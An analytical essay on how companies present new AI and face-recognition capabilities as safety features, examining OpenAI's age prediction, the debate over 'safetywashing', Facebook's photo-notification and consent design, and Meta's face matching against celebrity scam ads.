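# New AI capabilities presented as safety or user-control features

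## What it means to present a new capability as protection

Technology companies often present a new AI capability as a safety feature or a way to give users control. The new capability may be recognising faces, remembering earlier conversations, estimating something a person never stated, or acting without being asked. Any of these can protect someone, but companies, researchers and regulators disagree about how to tell a launch that reduces harm from one that mostly extends what a product can do.

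A recent case is age prediction in ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch statement of 20 January, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), describes a model that estimates from a person's behaviour whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the model estimates that it does, ChatGPT automatically applies extra restrictions. Such restrictions already applied to teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up, and the new model is meant to identify those who didn't.

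### The four parts of a launch

When a company presents a new AI capability as protection, the launch has four parts, which are easier to judge separately. The first is the harm the company names. The second is a capability expansion, which means the system reads new data, draws new inferences, keeps information longer or takes new actions. The third is a protective output for the user, such as a warning or a filter. The fourth is the controls, the settings that let people limit or stop the feature. The company's protective claim is its statement that the launch reduces a named harm or gives users more control.

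The launch statement and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, supply all four parts for the example.

| Part | Age prediction in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Harm named | Teenagers' exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting |
| Capability added | Reading of account age, stated age, times of use, usage patterns and general topics of conversation; an inference about age, which can change over time; an automatic move into "ChatGPT for Teens" |
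| Protective output | Less of the content above, some limits on features, no advertisements |
| Controls | An age check by selfie or government ID through Persona, an outside company, after which prediction stops; an email address for objections |

In the second row, the help page lists conversation topics among its examples of signals, but the January statement did not. Using what people talk about as a signal goes further than using when they log in.

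Some controls are also opt-in, meaning they stay off until a person turns them on, while others run by default until a person turns them off. Age prediction is on by default, which is understandable because a 14-year-old who entered a false birth year is unlikely to opt in.

Any such system is best compared with a less capable design aimed at the same harm. Here, that is the older system, which relied on the age users stated. It needed very little data but missed every teenager who lied. The case for prediction therefore depends on how many more teenagers it finds and how many adults it restricts by mistake. OpenAI gives neither number in the two documents. It concedes that the predictions are imperfect and says it defaults to the safer experience when unsure, so some adults will be wrongly restricted.

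### Old harms, new switches and other people's data

Announcements tend to combine several claims that need different evidence. One is that the feature reduces a harm that existed before the launch. OpenAI can make that claim about teenagers' exposure to violent role play, although the chatbot was one source of that exposure. To support it, the company would have to show that teenagers now encounter less of this material, or come to less harm, than they would without the feature.

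A control that lets people opt out of a new capability can at best return them to where they stood before it launched. For example, an adult who does not want OpenAI to estimate their age can verify it through Persona, if the option is available for their account. OpenAI made no such estimate before the launch, and avoiding it now requires a selfie or a picture of an identity document. OpenAI says that it never receives the image and that Persona deletes it within seven days of verification. Those limits make the control less intrusive, but it still doesn't reduce any harm that existed before the launch.

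A feature can also protect its users by processing data about bystanders, people who do not use it. Facebook's photo notifications alerted users to photographs in which they appeared, which required software to examine other people's faces too. An assistant that searches a mailbox for scams reads messages from everyone who wrote to that address. The user receives the warnings and holds the controls, while bystanders often have neither. Total risk can stay level or rise even as risk to users falls, and a company that measures only risk to its users will not notice.

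### Why motive does not settle the matter

Protection often requires capability. A filter, for example, has to read content to block it. *ADEPTS* (2025), a design framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), lists "proactive safety" as one of six capabilities an agent should have, meaning that the agent should prevent harm to people, data or property before and during a task. To do this, the agent has to foresee the results of its actions and notice when something is going wrong, and both skills are useful for many purposes besides safety.

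Age prediction serves a commercial purpose as well as a protective one, because the classifier that shields minors also lets OpenAI offer adults a wider product. OpenAI wrote in its launch statement that the system lets it "treat adults like adults". The Decoder's news report *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* connects the launch to an earlier announcement that adults would get access to some restricted material, which required OpenAI to sort users by age first. The report also notes that the launch followed cases in which teenagers had become dangerously dependent on chatbots, and that some of those teenagers died.

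A company's motive can be a reason to look harder at its claim that a feature is protective, but judging the claim requires comparing what the feature does with what the narrow version would do. OpenAI's classifier might leave teenagers better off even if the wider product was the real reason for building it. Sincere concern for children would not rule out the classifier being inaccurate or reading more than it needs to.

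### Where the word "safetywashing" came from

Some people suspect such launches of "safetywashing", a term that Scholl (2022) proposed in *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Scholl modeled the term on greenwashing, in which companies present themselves or their products as friendlier to the environment than they are. Scholl thought greenwashing could still do some good. For example, Scholl guessed that hotel signs discouraging guests from having their towels washed probably help a little, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, even though hotels also save on water.

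Scholl's AI example was an unnamed company that planned to train transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models) to use every API in the world. An API is an interface that lets one program operate another. Scholl wrote that the company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would collect feedback on people's preferences and help AI systems do what people want. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good to safety, but said this guess was based only on the company's website, without consulting anyone there.

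The description fits Adept, a start-up that launched in April 2022 with $65 million and a plan to train a model on "every software tool and API that people use today". Its press release describes a "practical path to general intelligence that puts people in the driver's seat", but does not use the phrase "safest path". In its launch post, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2022), Adept expected its system to become "more helpful and aligned with every human interaction". This is partly right, because a model that learns from users' corrections does learn about their wishes. But the same corrections also make it better at operating software, and it is unclear from the argument which effect is larger.

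Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. In the replies to *Safetywashing*, one reader recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. A January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, applied the idea to company conduct in general. A firm might, for instance, publicize its safety team heavily but give it little power.

Critics of the label answered that the comparison with greenwashing is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can measure a company's emissions but have no agreed measure of progress towards safe AI. People can then use the label to attack anyone who ranks the risks differently. For example, some people think a researcher who works on hateful output is improving safety, while others think that researcher is avoiding the real problem.

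Later arguments on LessWrong were about intent. Some researchers take the charge as an accusation of bad faith, and object that a sincere person can be wrong about what helps. Others reply that money biases judgement even when nobody intends to deceive, and cite scientists employed by tobacco companies as an example. In an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a similar charge against technical safety methods themselves, arguing that they provide only a "safety veneer" over models that are unsafe by design.

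Safetywashing can be defined as presenting work that mainly advances capability as work that advances safety. This definition is easier to apply because it leaves out intent. It also allows an accusation of safetywashing to be tested against evidence, and researchers have since built a statistical test for AI benchmarks.

### What companies and researchers mean by "safety"

The critics are right that the meaning of "safety" is unsettled. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare how the word is used in AI and in safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for electronics and cars. In safety science, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so calling a system safe depends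 on a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam described "concept creep", in which words for harm come to cover more over time. They can spread sideways to new kinds of harm, as "bullying" did when people began to apply it to adults at work and to messages online. They can also spread downwards to milder cases, as "bullying" did when it came to include single or unintended acts. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has spread sideways to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and to the possible extinction of humanity. They say it has also spread downwards, from injury and trauma to mood and emotional wellbeing.

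Their evidence comes from examples in government papers, institute reports and research articles. They did not count how often writers used each sense in each year, and they concede in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, so the comparison is between fields as well as periods. The examples show that the word now has a very broad meaning, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly it broadened.

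Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress. A broad meaning of "safety" encourages developers to look for harms they used to ignore. It can also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because developers have to specify which harms they mean. But it also leads to disputes about what the field covers, and general gains in ability can pass as safety gains. Age prediction addresses harms on both sides of the old boundary. A viral challenge that injures a child is a safety problem in the engineer's sense, while content that promotes extreme beauty standards counts as one mostly because the term has spread downward to less severe harms. The announcement uses "safety" for both, though a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

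De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the language that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use on their own websites. They searched the sites for seven terms: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. The top 25 results per company gave them 75 documents, made up of 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and nine help or research pages. They finished collecting by July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language establishes authority and assigns roles. Two of the researchers developed a shared set of codes and tested it on samples before the first author coded the whole collection.

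They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society, and left it unclear who would answer for harm after it happened. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules. The companies also described safety as a process that continues after release. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and presented gradual release as a way to learn the rest.

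This last finding bears most directly on new features. If safety comes from observing how people use a product, releasing the product and monitoring its users both become safety measures. One of the study's examples is Clio, a system Anthropic uses to find coordinated misuse by analysing real conversations. Anthropic describes Clio as privacy-preserving. It also gives Anthropic the capability to draw new inferences from what users write.

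De and colleagues tested no products and excluded marketing material they judged irrelevant to safety, so their results concern the companies' general language more than individual launches. They read only public documents, and a company may have clear internal lines of accountability that it never publishes. They also use the broad definition of safety that Fearnley and Habli describe, which includes equitable access and transparency. A reader who uses the engineering definition will find some of the omissions less serious, but the vagueness about who is accountable for harm is a gap under either definition.

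### Purposes, and what happens to them later

How broadly a company defines "safety" has legal consequences, because European data protection law ties the use of personal data to the purpose for which it was collected. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires that purpose to be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and its principle of purpose limitation bars an organisation from reusing the data for an incompatible one. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains that, under data minimisation, the organisation may process only the personal data necessary for the purpose.

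Both rules weaken as the purpose grows vaguer. Nearly any record might count as necessary for "safety". But if the purpose is to estimate whether an account holder is under 18, a regulator can ask how much conversation topics improve the estimate's accuracy, and whether the improvement justifies reading them.

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one for which the company introduced it. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in a data-processing system's proper function. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that such changes should not be treated as exceptions, because the ease of repurposing software is a core feature of algorithmic systems. On this view, the risk exists wherever an organisation holds data, whatever purpose it announced at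 launch.

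## Facebook's photo notifications and the face recognition behind them

Since 2010 Facebook had held data about users' faces to suggest whom to tag, or label by name, in a newly uploaded photo. In December 2017 it began using the same data to notify people about photos of them that nobody had tagged.

In *Managing Your Identity on Facebook With Face Recognition Technology*, Quiñonero Candela (2017), Facebook's director of applied machine learning, presented the change as "new, optional tools to help people better manage their identity". The post described three features: the notice about untagged photos, which Facebook later called Photo Review; an alert when somebody else used a picture of the user as a profile photo; and the addition of names to the photo descriptions that blind people hear through a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud.

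### From a tagged photo to a notice

All three features depended on the face template, a string of numbers that Facebook computed from photos in which a user was already tagged. Photos of the same face should give more similar numbers than photos of different faces. When someone uploaded a new photo, Facebook's software compared the faces in it with the templates of what Gizmodo's *Facebook’s New Face Recognition Features* calls "relevant users". If a face matched a user who had permission to see the post, Facebook notified that user. They could then tag themselves, stay untagged, contact the poster, or report the photo.

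Nipun Mather, a product manager at Facebook, said in a Bloomberg interview carried by TechCentral that the software could identify most users in head-on photos. It could not identify faces that were obscured, in shadow or at unusual angles, and it would struggle with identical twins. When its confidence was low, it left the face unnamed. This spares people false alerts but also means that they are not notified about some photos of themselves. The software probably misses pictures taken without the subject's knowledge more often than most, since few people in them are facing the camera.

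Tag suggestions, the older feature, used the same templates but left the decision to a person. Facebook suggested a friend's name to the user uploading a photo, and the friend was notified only if the uploader accepted the suggestion. The new feature removed that step, as WHYY's *Facebook expands use of facial recognition to ID users in photos* pointed out at the launch, so a match alone was enough to trigger a notice. People in a photo might therefore find out about it even if the uploader had chosen not to tag them.

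The photo notice needed little new analysis because Facebook was already comparing uploads with face templates. The new capability was mainly that Facebook now notified people after a match. The profile-photo alert went further because it covered pictures posted by anyone on the network, which required Facebook to look for matches well beyond the uploader's friends. This alert had the clearest protective purpose of the features and also involved the widest search.

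Facebook also stood to gain from the notices. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s AI Will Tell You When Any Picture of Your Face Gets Uploaded* quotes Tom Simonite of Wired, who wrote that more notifications mean more activity and more ad views. Simonite added that people who tag themselves give Facebook more data for targeting ads. Each new tag also gave the company another labelled photo of that person's face.

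*Facebook's Push for Facial Recognition Prompts Privacy Alarms* (Singer, 2018) reports that Facebook researchers trained face-matching software in 2014 on four million labelled images, which they described as the largest collection of its kind to date. Brian Brackeen, chief executive of the face recognition company Kairos, told Singer that people who answered "Is this Jill?" did not realise they were helping to improve an algorithm.

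The idea of using recognition to protect privacy predated the launch. In 2015 Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, suggested that a new recognition algorithm could help people find out when someone else uploaded a photo of them (Fortune, 2015). The algorithm was 83% accurate and could recognize people without their faces showing. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presented LeCun's suggestion alongside a critic's reply that a machine-readable face becomes "a resource that others control". Both could be right, since the same system can tell people about more photos of themselves and give a company a new way to find them.

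### Which photos the notices covered

Rob Sherman, Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, described the photo notice as a "privacy feature" in an interview for The Verge's *Facebook’s facial recognition now looks for you in photos you’re not tagged in* (2017). Sherman's reasoning was that people might not know when someone had posted a photo of them. The protective claim therefore depends on which photos the notices covered. The launch post and the company's interviews give this picture:

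| Situation | Did the person in the photo get a notice? |
|---|---|
| A friend posts a photo that the person is able to see | Yes |
| Someone with mutual friends posts a photo publicly | Yes |
| A stranger shares a photo only with their own friends | No |
| Someone posted the photo before the launch | No |
| The face is in shadow, obscured or at an unusual angle | Probably not |
| A stranger uses the photo as a profile picture | Yes, anywhere on Facebook |
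| The person has no account, or has switched face recognition off | No, because Facebook has no template to match |

Facebook notified users only about photos they could already open, which excluded many of the most worrying cases. Someone who shares a humiliating picture in a closed group is unlikely to include its subject, and in that case Facebook did not notify the subject. The feature could save users from searching for photos of themselves, but it could not reveal photos hidden from them.

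Facebook had this rule because a notice about a restricted post would have revealed the post to someone its author had chosen to exclude. Quiñonero Candela stressed that the company always respected the author's privacy setting. The rule also protected some vulnerable people, such as a user who hid family photos from a former partner who appeared in them. But it meant that the notices could do little about photos deliberately hidden from the people in them.

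Users who received a notice could not remove the photo. They could ask the person who had posted it to take it down, or report it to Facebook, whose staff would apply the site's general rules. According to *Facebook unveils AI-powered feature to help the blind use its site* (2017), an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, the company left the final decision to the person posting on the grounds that a speaker at a public event, for example, should not be able to control which pictures the audience shares.

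The notices could also help a harasser. The Verge described how someone who could not message a target directly might upload a picture of them, edited to include an abusive joke. If the post was public and the two had mutual friends, Facebook would recognise the target's face and alert them to the picture. A profile photo would trigger the alert even without mutual friends. Facebook replied that the target could report the picture or turn face recognition off. But turning it off would also have ended alerts about impersonation, which someone facing a persistent harasser might particularly want.

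The launch post contains no figures on how many unwelcome photos people had previously missed or how often a notice was likely to lead to a photo's removal. The notices plausibly helped some users, but an outsider would need those figures to judge how many.

### Impersonation and the narrower tools

The profile-photo alert had a more specific purpose, which Facebook said was to stop people from impersonating others. In *Facebook to Send an Alert When Someone Uploads a Photo of You*, Vanian (2017) asked about the problem, and Mather acknowledged that impersonation was minor but important, without saying how many incidents there were. A minor problem can still justify a safeguard, especially if its victims suffer badly. But without a number, nobody outside Facebook could weigh the benefit against the drawbacks of searching profile photos across the whole network.

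Facebook already had a less capable tool against impersonation. Snyder (2016) reported in *Facebook’s New Feature Will Protect You From Catfish* that in November 2015 Facebook started testing a feature that warned users when someone seemed to be mimicking their account. By March 2016 the warning was active in about 75% of the world, according to Engadget (2016), and Facebook manually reviewed suspected impersonators when a user confirmed the impersonation. Quiñonero Candela wrote in December 2017 that Facebook would "soon begin using face recognition technology" on profile photos, which suggests that the earlier warning worked without it.

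In June 2017 the company also introduced an optional guard for profile pictures in India. Other people could no longer download a guarded picture or share it on Facebook, and strangers could not tag anyone in it. Facebook also tried to block screenshots on Android devices. In the same announcement, Facebook (2017) offered decorative overlays for profile pictures and reported that others were at least 75% less likely to copy a picture that had one.

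That figure comes from preliminary tests and measures copying, which is only one step towards impersonation. Still, copying is close to the harm, and Facebook reduced it without analysing anyone's face. Neither the guard nor the overlay can stop an impersonator from using a photo they already have or find elsewhere, but face recognition could catch those cases. Facebook would have made a stronger argument for the wider system if its launch post had shown how many impersonators the system caught that the earlier warning had missed.

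### One switch for protection, tagging and accessibility

Facebook controlled all these features with a single setting, so a user who wanted a warning about impersonators also had to accept tag suggestions. Sherman (2017), in *Hard Questions*, expected some people to call this an "all or nothing" approach. Sherman answered that the company's research had found that people wanted to be able to turn face recognition off completely, and that most would find one master switch easier than a long list of products.

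A master switch is a good way to let people opt out of everything at once, and Facebook could have kept it while adding separate switches for people who wanted only some of the features. The single setting also made it harder to learn what people valued, because leaving it on did not show whether a user wanted protection, easier tagging or neither.

If someone had already turned tag suggestions off, Facebook kept face recognition off until that person changed the setting. Other users in the countries covered got the new features by default. Facebook confirmed to Gizmodo that it had also turned on tag suggestions by default when it introduced them, so people who had never opened their settings were now part of the expanded system. The tools were "optional" in that these users could opt out at any time, and Facebook said it would then delete their template.

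Facebook's software did not recognise people who had opted out, but it still had to analyse the other faces in a photo, including those of bystanders, to find users who had the setting on. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Singer that Facebook's talk of protecting privacy "doesn't get at the fact that they are scanning every photo". In an April 2018 complaint, recorded in EPIC's *In re Facebook and Facial Recognition (2018)*, privacy groups objected that Facebook analysed faces without consent from either the person pictured or the person who uploaded the photo.

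Facebook spokesperson Rochelle Nadhiri replied that if the system found no match, it did not identify the face and deleted the data immediately. This means Facebook was not building templates of people who had refused, though the system still processed their faces whenever someone else uploaded a picture of them.

The benefit to blind users was clearer. Matt King, a blind engineer at Facebook, could now learn which friends were in a photo even when nobody had tagged them. Janni Lehrer-Stein, a volunteer adviser to the company who had lost her sight by the age of 46, told the Associated Press that the names would help her enjoy photos of her daughter's graduation. Face recognition gave blind users information that sighted users already had, but only if the people in the photos had the setting on.

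Facebook had also tested an earlier version of the descriptions, without names, more rigorously than it reported testing the photo notices. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes a two-week field study of about 9,000 iPhone users who relied on the VoiceOver screen reader. Researchers randomly assigned people to receive the descriptions or not, then compared their activity and survey answers. A similar trial could have measured whether photo notices helped people find and deal with pictures they objected to.

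Sherman also made a broader argument, comparing face recognition to the cheap cameras that alarmed newspapers in 1888. Society responded by restricting harmful uses, such as stalking, and did not require a licence to own a camera. The comparison is a useful warning against banning a technology for its worst uses, but it is weaker on identification, which troubled critics, because a camera records a face without identifying the person. Sherman also promised that Facebook had "no plans" for features that would tell strangers who someone was.

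### The European consent screens

Facebook had stopped using face recognition in Europe in 2012 and agreed with regulators to delete the face data (IAPP, 2012). The December 2017 launch therefore left out the European Union, along with Canada. In April 2018 the company announced that it would bring the technology back to Europe. *Facebook Really Wants to Bring Back Its Face-Scanning Tech in Europe* (Meyer, 2018) warned that the plan might be illegal. Under the GDPR, which took effect that May, Facebook needed explicit consent to process people's faces this way. It asked for that consent in a pop-up about privacy settings.

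*Deceived by Design* (2018), a report by the government-funded Norwegian Consumer Council, examined this pop-up, a similar one from Google and the privacy screens in a Windows 10 update. The council's researchers set up dummy accounts in April and May 2018, went through the settings on phones and desktop computers, and compared the results with their own accounts. They looked at default settings, the number of clicks each choice took, the design of the buttons and the wording.

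On one Facebook screen, users who pressed the blue "Accept and continue" button turned on face recognition, while those who wanted it off had to open a separate menu behind a grey button. The screen's heading was "Turn on face recognition if you want us to use this technology", from which a reader would reasonably infer that it was off. The council called this a hidden default.

Users could get through the pop-up in four clicks if they accepted everything, but needed 13 to limit the use of their data. Those totals also include a choice about advertising based on data from other companies. On the face recognition screen, refusing took four more clicks than accepting. Windows 10 users needed the same number of clicks for either answer, so a more balanced design was possible.

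The wording added to the pressure. Facebook told Europeans that face recognition could help "protect you from a stranger using your photo to impersonate you" and could tell people with visual impairments who was in a photo. Users who went on to the settings read that if they kept face recognition off, Facebook could not use it against such an impersonator, and blind people would not be told when those users were in a photo unless someone had tagged them. These statements accurately described the features, but the council objected to what Facebook left out.

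Facebook wrote that recognising people in other photos and videos would help it "create a better experience", but did not mention any limits on how it might use that information. The council suggested that such data could be used to target advertisements at people's emotional states or to identify people who wanted to remain anonymous, though it did not find that Facebook was doing either. The wording also left out how common impersonation was, which readers needed to know to judge how much protection they would be giving up.

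Some of the company's patent applications described uses very different from the protective ones in the pop-up. In one, cameras in a shop would match customers' faces with their social media profiles and compute a "trust level" for each shopper, which could give trusted customers access to locked display cases. Nadhiri told Singer that Facebook often sought patents for technology it never used and that the filings did not indicate its plans. A patent application is weak evidence of what a company will do, but this one shows that Facebook had considered commercial uses for the same capability.

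The council tested only a small number of accounts and acknowledged that other people might have seen different screens. It did not show the companies its results before publication. It analysed the design but did not measure how users responded, so the study does not show how many Europeans turned on face recognition because of the wording or the extra clicks. Still, the council observed the click counts and the hidden default directly, and they are enough to cast doubt on whether pressing "Accept and continue" expressed a real choice about face recognition.

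Viviane Reding, who had proposed the GDPR as the European Union's justice commissioner, told Singer that Facebook's message amounted to a threat because it implied that anyone who refused face recognition would be in danger. She called this an attempt to manipulate consent. Biometric Update's *Facebook faces allegations of privacy violations and manipulating consent for facial recognition* includes both the charge and Nadhiri's reply that the company gave people clear information in simple language. Nadhiri also told Singer that Facebook had designed the consent process to comply with the new law and had shown its approach to European regulators in advance.

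Reding's complaint was that users would feel pressured by the setting, and clear wording does not answer that, since a simple warning can create more pressure than a complicated one. Facebook had shown regulators the plan, but that did not mean they had approved it. The Irish regulator, which supervised Facebook in Europe, had asked the company specific questions about the technology and was still assessing its answers that July.

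### The 2019 setting and the 2021 shutdown

In September 2019 Facebook changed the default for some users. Narayanan announced in *An Update About Face Recognition on Facebook* that new members and people who still had the old tag suggestions setting would get the broader face recognition setting. Those with the old setting would see a notice with buttons to turn face recognition on or keep it off. If they did nothing, face recognition, Photo Review and tag suggestions would all stay off. This corrected one of the main faults in the earlier launch, because users now had to turn face recognition on before Facebook applied it to them.

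But people who already had the face recognition setting received no notice. According to EFF, Facebook had moved many, and perhaps most, existing users to that setting by default in December 2017. They stayed enrolled unless they found the switch and turned it off.

In a further post, EFF pointed out that Facebook had made the change under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which the announcement did not mention. EFF welcomed the new default but thought the notice still left out risks people needed to know about. Hackers could steal face templates, and a face, unlike a password, is very hard to change after a leak. Employees could also misuse the templates, and governments could seize them. The company might also find new ways to profit from old data, a form of function creep.

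Two years later the company, by then renamed Meta, shut the system down. When a US senator had asked Facebook in 2012 how many templates it held, Sherman (2012), in *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken*, had declined to answer, calling the number "sensitive and proprietary". The public learned the scale of the database when Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, said that the company would delete more than a billion templates.

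Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had "opted in" to face recognition. DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system* put the number at about 640 million people. "Opted in" fits users who turned the setting on in response to the 2019 notice, but it's a stretch for anyone Facebook had enrolled by default who never switched it off.

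Pesenti cited growing concern about the technology in society and the lack of clear rules from regulators. Ortutay (2021) reported for the Associated Press that this concern extended to misuse by governments and police. Pesenti still described face recognition as a powerful tool against fraud and impersonation, and did not say that the features had failed. The company argued that the benefits of particular uses no longer outweighed the concerns about the technology as a whole.

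The shutdown ended both photo notices and suggested tags. It also removed names from the photo descriptions for blind users, which had identified people in about 4% of photos. Pesenti treated the loss of these names as a difficult trade-off, because telling a blind person that a photo shows an old school friend makes the site more accessible. Pesenti's post doesn't estimate how many people the notices or impersonation alerts had protected, and this evidence was also missing at the launch.

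Meta kept the option to use face recognition for narrower tasks, such as helping people get back into a locked account or verify their identity for a financial product. For these tasks, the software can check whether a person is who they say they are without trying to identify everyone in a photo. Pesenti also saw promise in on-device processing, which lets a phone recognise its owner without sending face data to a company's server.

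*Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who observed that Meta was deleting its face templates but keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model. Facebook could no longer match new photos against the deleted templates, but people could still tag photos by hand. Meta therefore had a model and a supply of labelled faces from which it could, in principle, compute new templates. In 2024 it returned to face matching, this time to combat scams.

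## Face matching against scams, and cameras that search a neighbourhood

Meta announced on 21 October 2024 that it would use face recognition again, almost three years after it shut down Facebook's earlier system. It planned to use the technology to detect advertisements that misuse a celebrity's face and to help people regain access to their accounts. A year later Ring, the Amazon company that makes doorbell cameras, launched a feature that searches the cameras in a neighbourhood for a lost dog.

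Both features address real problems. But software that can find a celebrity in an ad can also find other people in other pictures. Cameras that search for a dog could, with different software, search for a person. Whether they are used in these ways depends on the limits the company sets and how easily it can change those limits later.

### Celebrity faces and video selfies

Meta calls ads "celeb bait" when scammers use a public figure's picture to lure people to a website that asks for money or personal details. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*, a launch post with later updates, describes adding face matching to a review process in which automated classifiers already checked the text, images and video of every ad. If the classifiers flag an ad as a possible scam showing a public figure at risk of such misuse, a second system compares the faces in the ad with that person's Facebook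 and Instagram profile pictures. Because celebrities also appear in many honest ads, Meta blocks a matching ad only if it also determines that the ad is a scam.

The second use is account recovery. When Meta thought someone had broken into an account, it used to require the owner to upload an official ID or certificate. Owners can now record a video selfie instead, and software compares it with the account's profile pictures. In 2021, Meta had left open the option of narrow checks like this one. It may be less intrusive for someone who would rather not send Meta a passport.

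Reuters' coverage of Meta, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force whose Facebook account was stolen in October 2024 by a hacker who used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four others in the military also lost money before Meta took the account offline. A video selfie might have ended the scam sooner. But by the recruiter's estimate, Meta had also received more than 100 reports about the account, which it could have acted on without new technology. Meta has not said in its launch post or the updates how many people have recovered accounts by selfie, or how many impostors have fooled the check.

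Meta promised to delete the facial data it generates from an ad after a single comparison, whether or not the faces match, and not to use that data for anything else. It also promised to delete the facial data from a video selfie after the comparison, but the post gives no deletion date for the video itself, which Meta encrypts and stores. These limits are tighter than those on the 2017 photo notifications, for which Facebook kept a template of every user who had the setting on.

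In the first countries, Meta enrolled public figures, notified them, and let them opt out. In the UK and the EU, they had to opt in. Meta does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is European data protection law. Requiring people to opt in has a drawback here that it did not have for photo notifications. The people who lose money to a fake endorsement are mostly the ad's viewers, so if a celebrity ignores Meta's invitation, their fans go without the protection.

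The system has grown since the first test:

| Date | What Meta added |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests of face matching in suspected scam ads and of video selfies |
| March 2025 | Both measures in the UK and EU; video selfies in South Korea; more public figures in the countries already covered |
| September 2025 | Matching against accounts that impersonate public figures in the UK, EU and South Korea; scam-ad matching in South Korea; a plan to extend the technology to Instagram |
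| Current help page | Matching to detect banned content about violent events and child sexual exploitation |

The last of these alters the technology's purpose as well as its reach. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* says that "in limited circumstances" the company now computes face data from "publicly accessible content" and compares it with what people upload, to find the perpetrators of violent events or child sexual exploitation. This is function creep, because Meta introduced the technology to protect celebrities from misuse of their faces and now also uses it to look for people who would never agree to the search. Few people would object to finding these perpetrators, and Meta has not clearly broken its original promise, which covered only facial data taken from ads. The help page does not explain how Meta chooses whose faces to look for.

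The system also processes the faces of bystanders, such as someone standing next to a celebrity in a scam ad. Meta says it processes these faces only temporarily, does not try to identify them, and deletes the data after the comparison. In 2018, Facebook gave much the same assurance about unmatched faces.

### What the figures show

In September 2025 Meta said that user reports of celeb bait ads, as a share of all ad impressions, had fallen by 22% worldwide in the first half of the year. It also said that in testing, expanding face recognition had more than doubled the number of these ads it could detect and remove, and that the protection now covered nearly 500,000 public figures.

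The 22% is the figure closest to what users experienced, but it can't be credited to face matching alone, and Meta doesn't claim otherwise. In its post, Meta says it had deployed "a number of initiatives", including face recognition. It had also begun charging suspected scammers more to win its ad auctions, and spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests in the following months showed a decline in scam reports. Face matching also didn't operate everywhere the figure covers. Public figures in the UK and EU could join only after the March announcement, and Meta did not apply it to scam ads in South Korea until after the half-year ended.

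Reports of scam ads overall were also falling. Meta said they had dropped by more than 50% in 15 months (Social Media Today, 2025), and Stone gave Reuters a figure of 58% over 18 months. A 22% fall in celeb bait reports every six months would add up to a fall of about 53% over 18 months. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and Meta may have calculated the figures differently, but it gives no sign that celeb bait, the one category with face matching, improved faster than scam ads in general.

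User reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, because people report only the scams they recognise and may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, according to an internal document that Reuters saw. That estimate didn't cover ads, but users who got no response when they reported messages had less reason to report ads.

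Another Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes how Meta tried to make scam ads look less common in Japan. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people there used to find scams in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The target, according to internal documents, was "prevalence perception". Stone replied that Meta removes these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. Each deletion does reduce the total, but if staff concentrate on the searches that regulators run, those results will improve faster than the platform as a whole.

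The doubling in tests is better evidence for face matching, because Meta attributes it specifically to that technology. It suggests that the classifiers had been missing many ads that a face comparison could confirm. But Meta didn't say what share of celeb-bait ads it caught before. A rise from 10% to a little over 20% would leave most of them running, while a rise from 45% to over 90% would nearly solve the problem. Meta also didn't say how many honest ads the system blocked by mistake. The count of 500,000 public figures measures how widely the system operates, not how many scams it stops.

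### Checking the advertiser instead of the face

Meta had a narrower option, which was to require advertisers to prove their identity before it accepted their ads. It could do this by collecting identity documents from advertisers, without using face data from anyone else. For most ads, a client needed only a user account, which anyone could create with a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number, so a scammer whom Meta banned could sign up again. Meta had already been requiring identity documents from US political advertisers since 2018.

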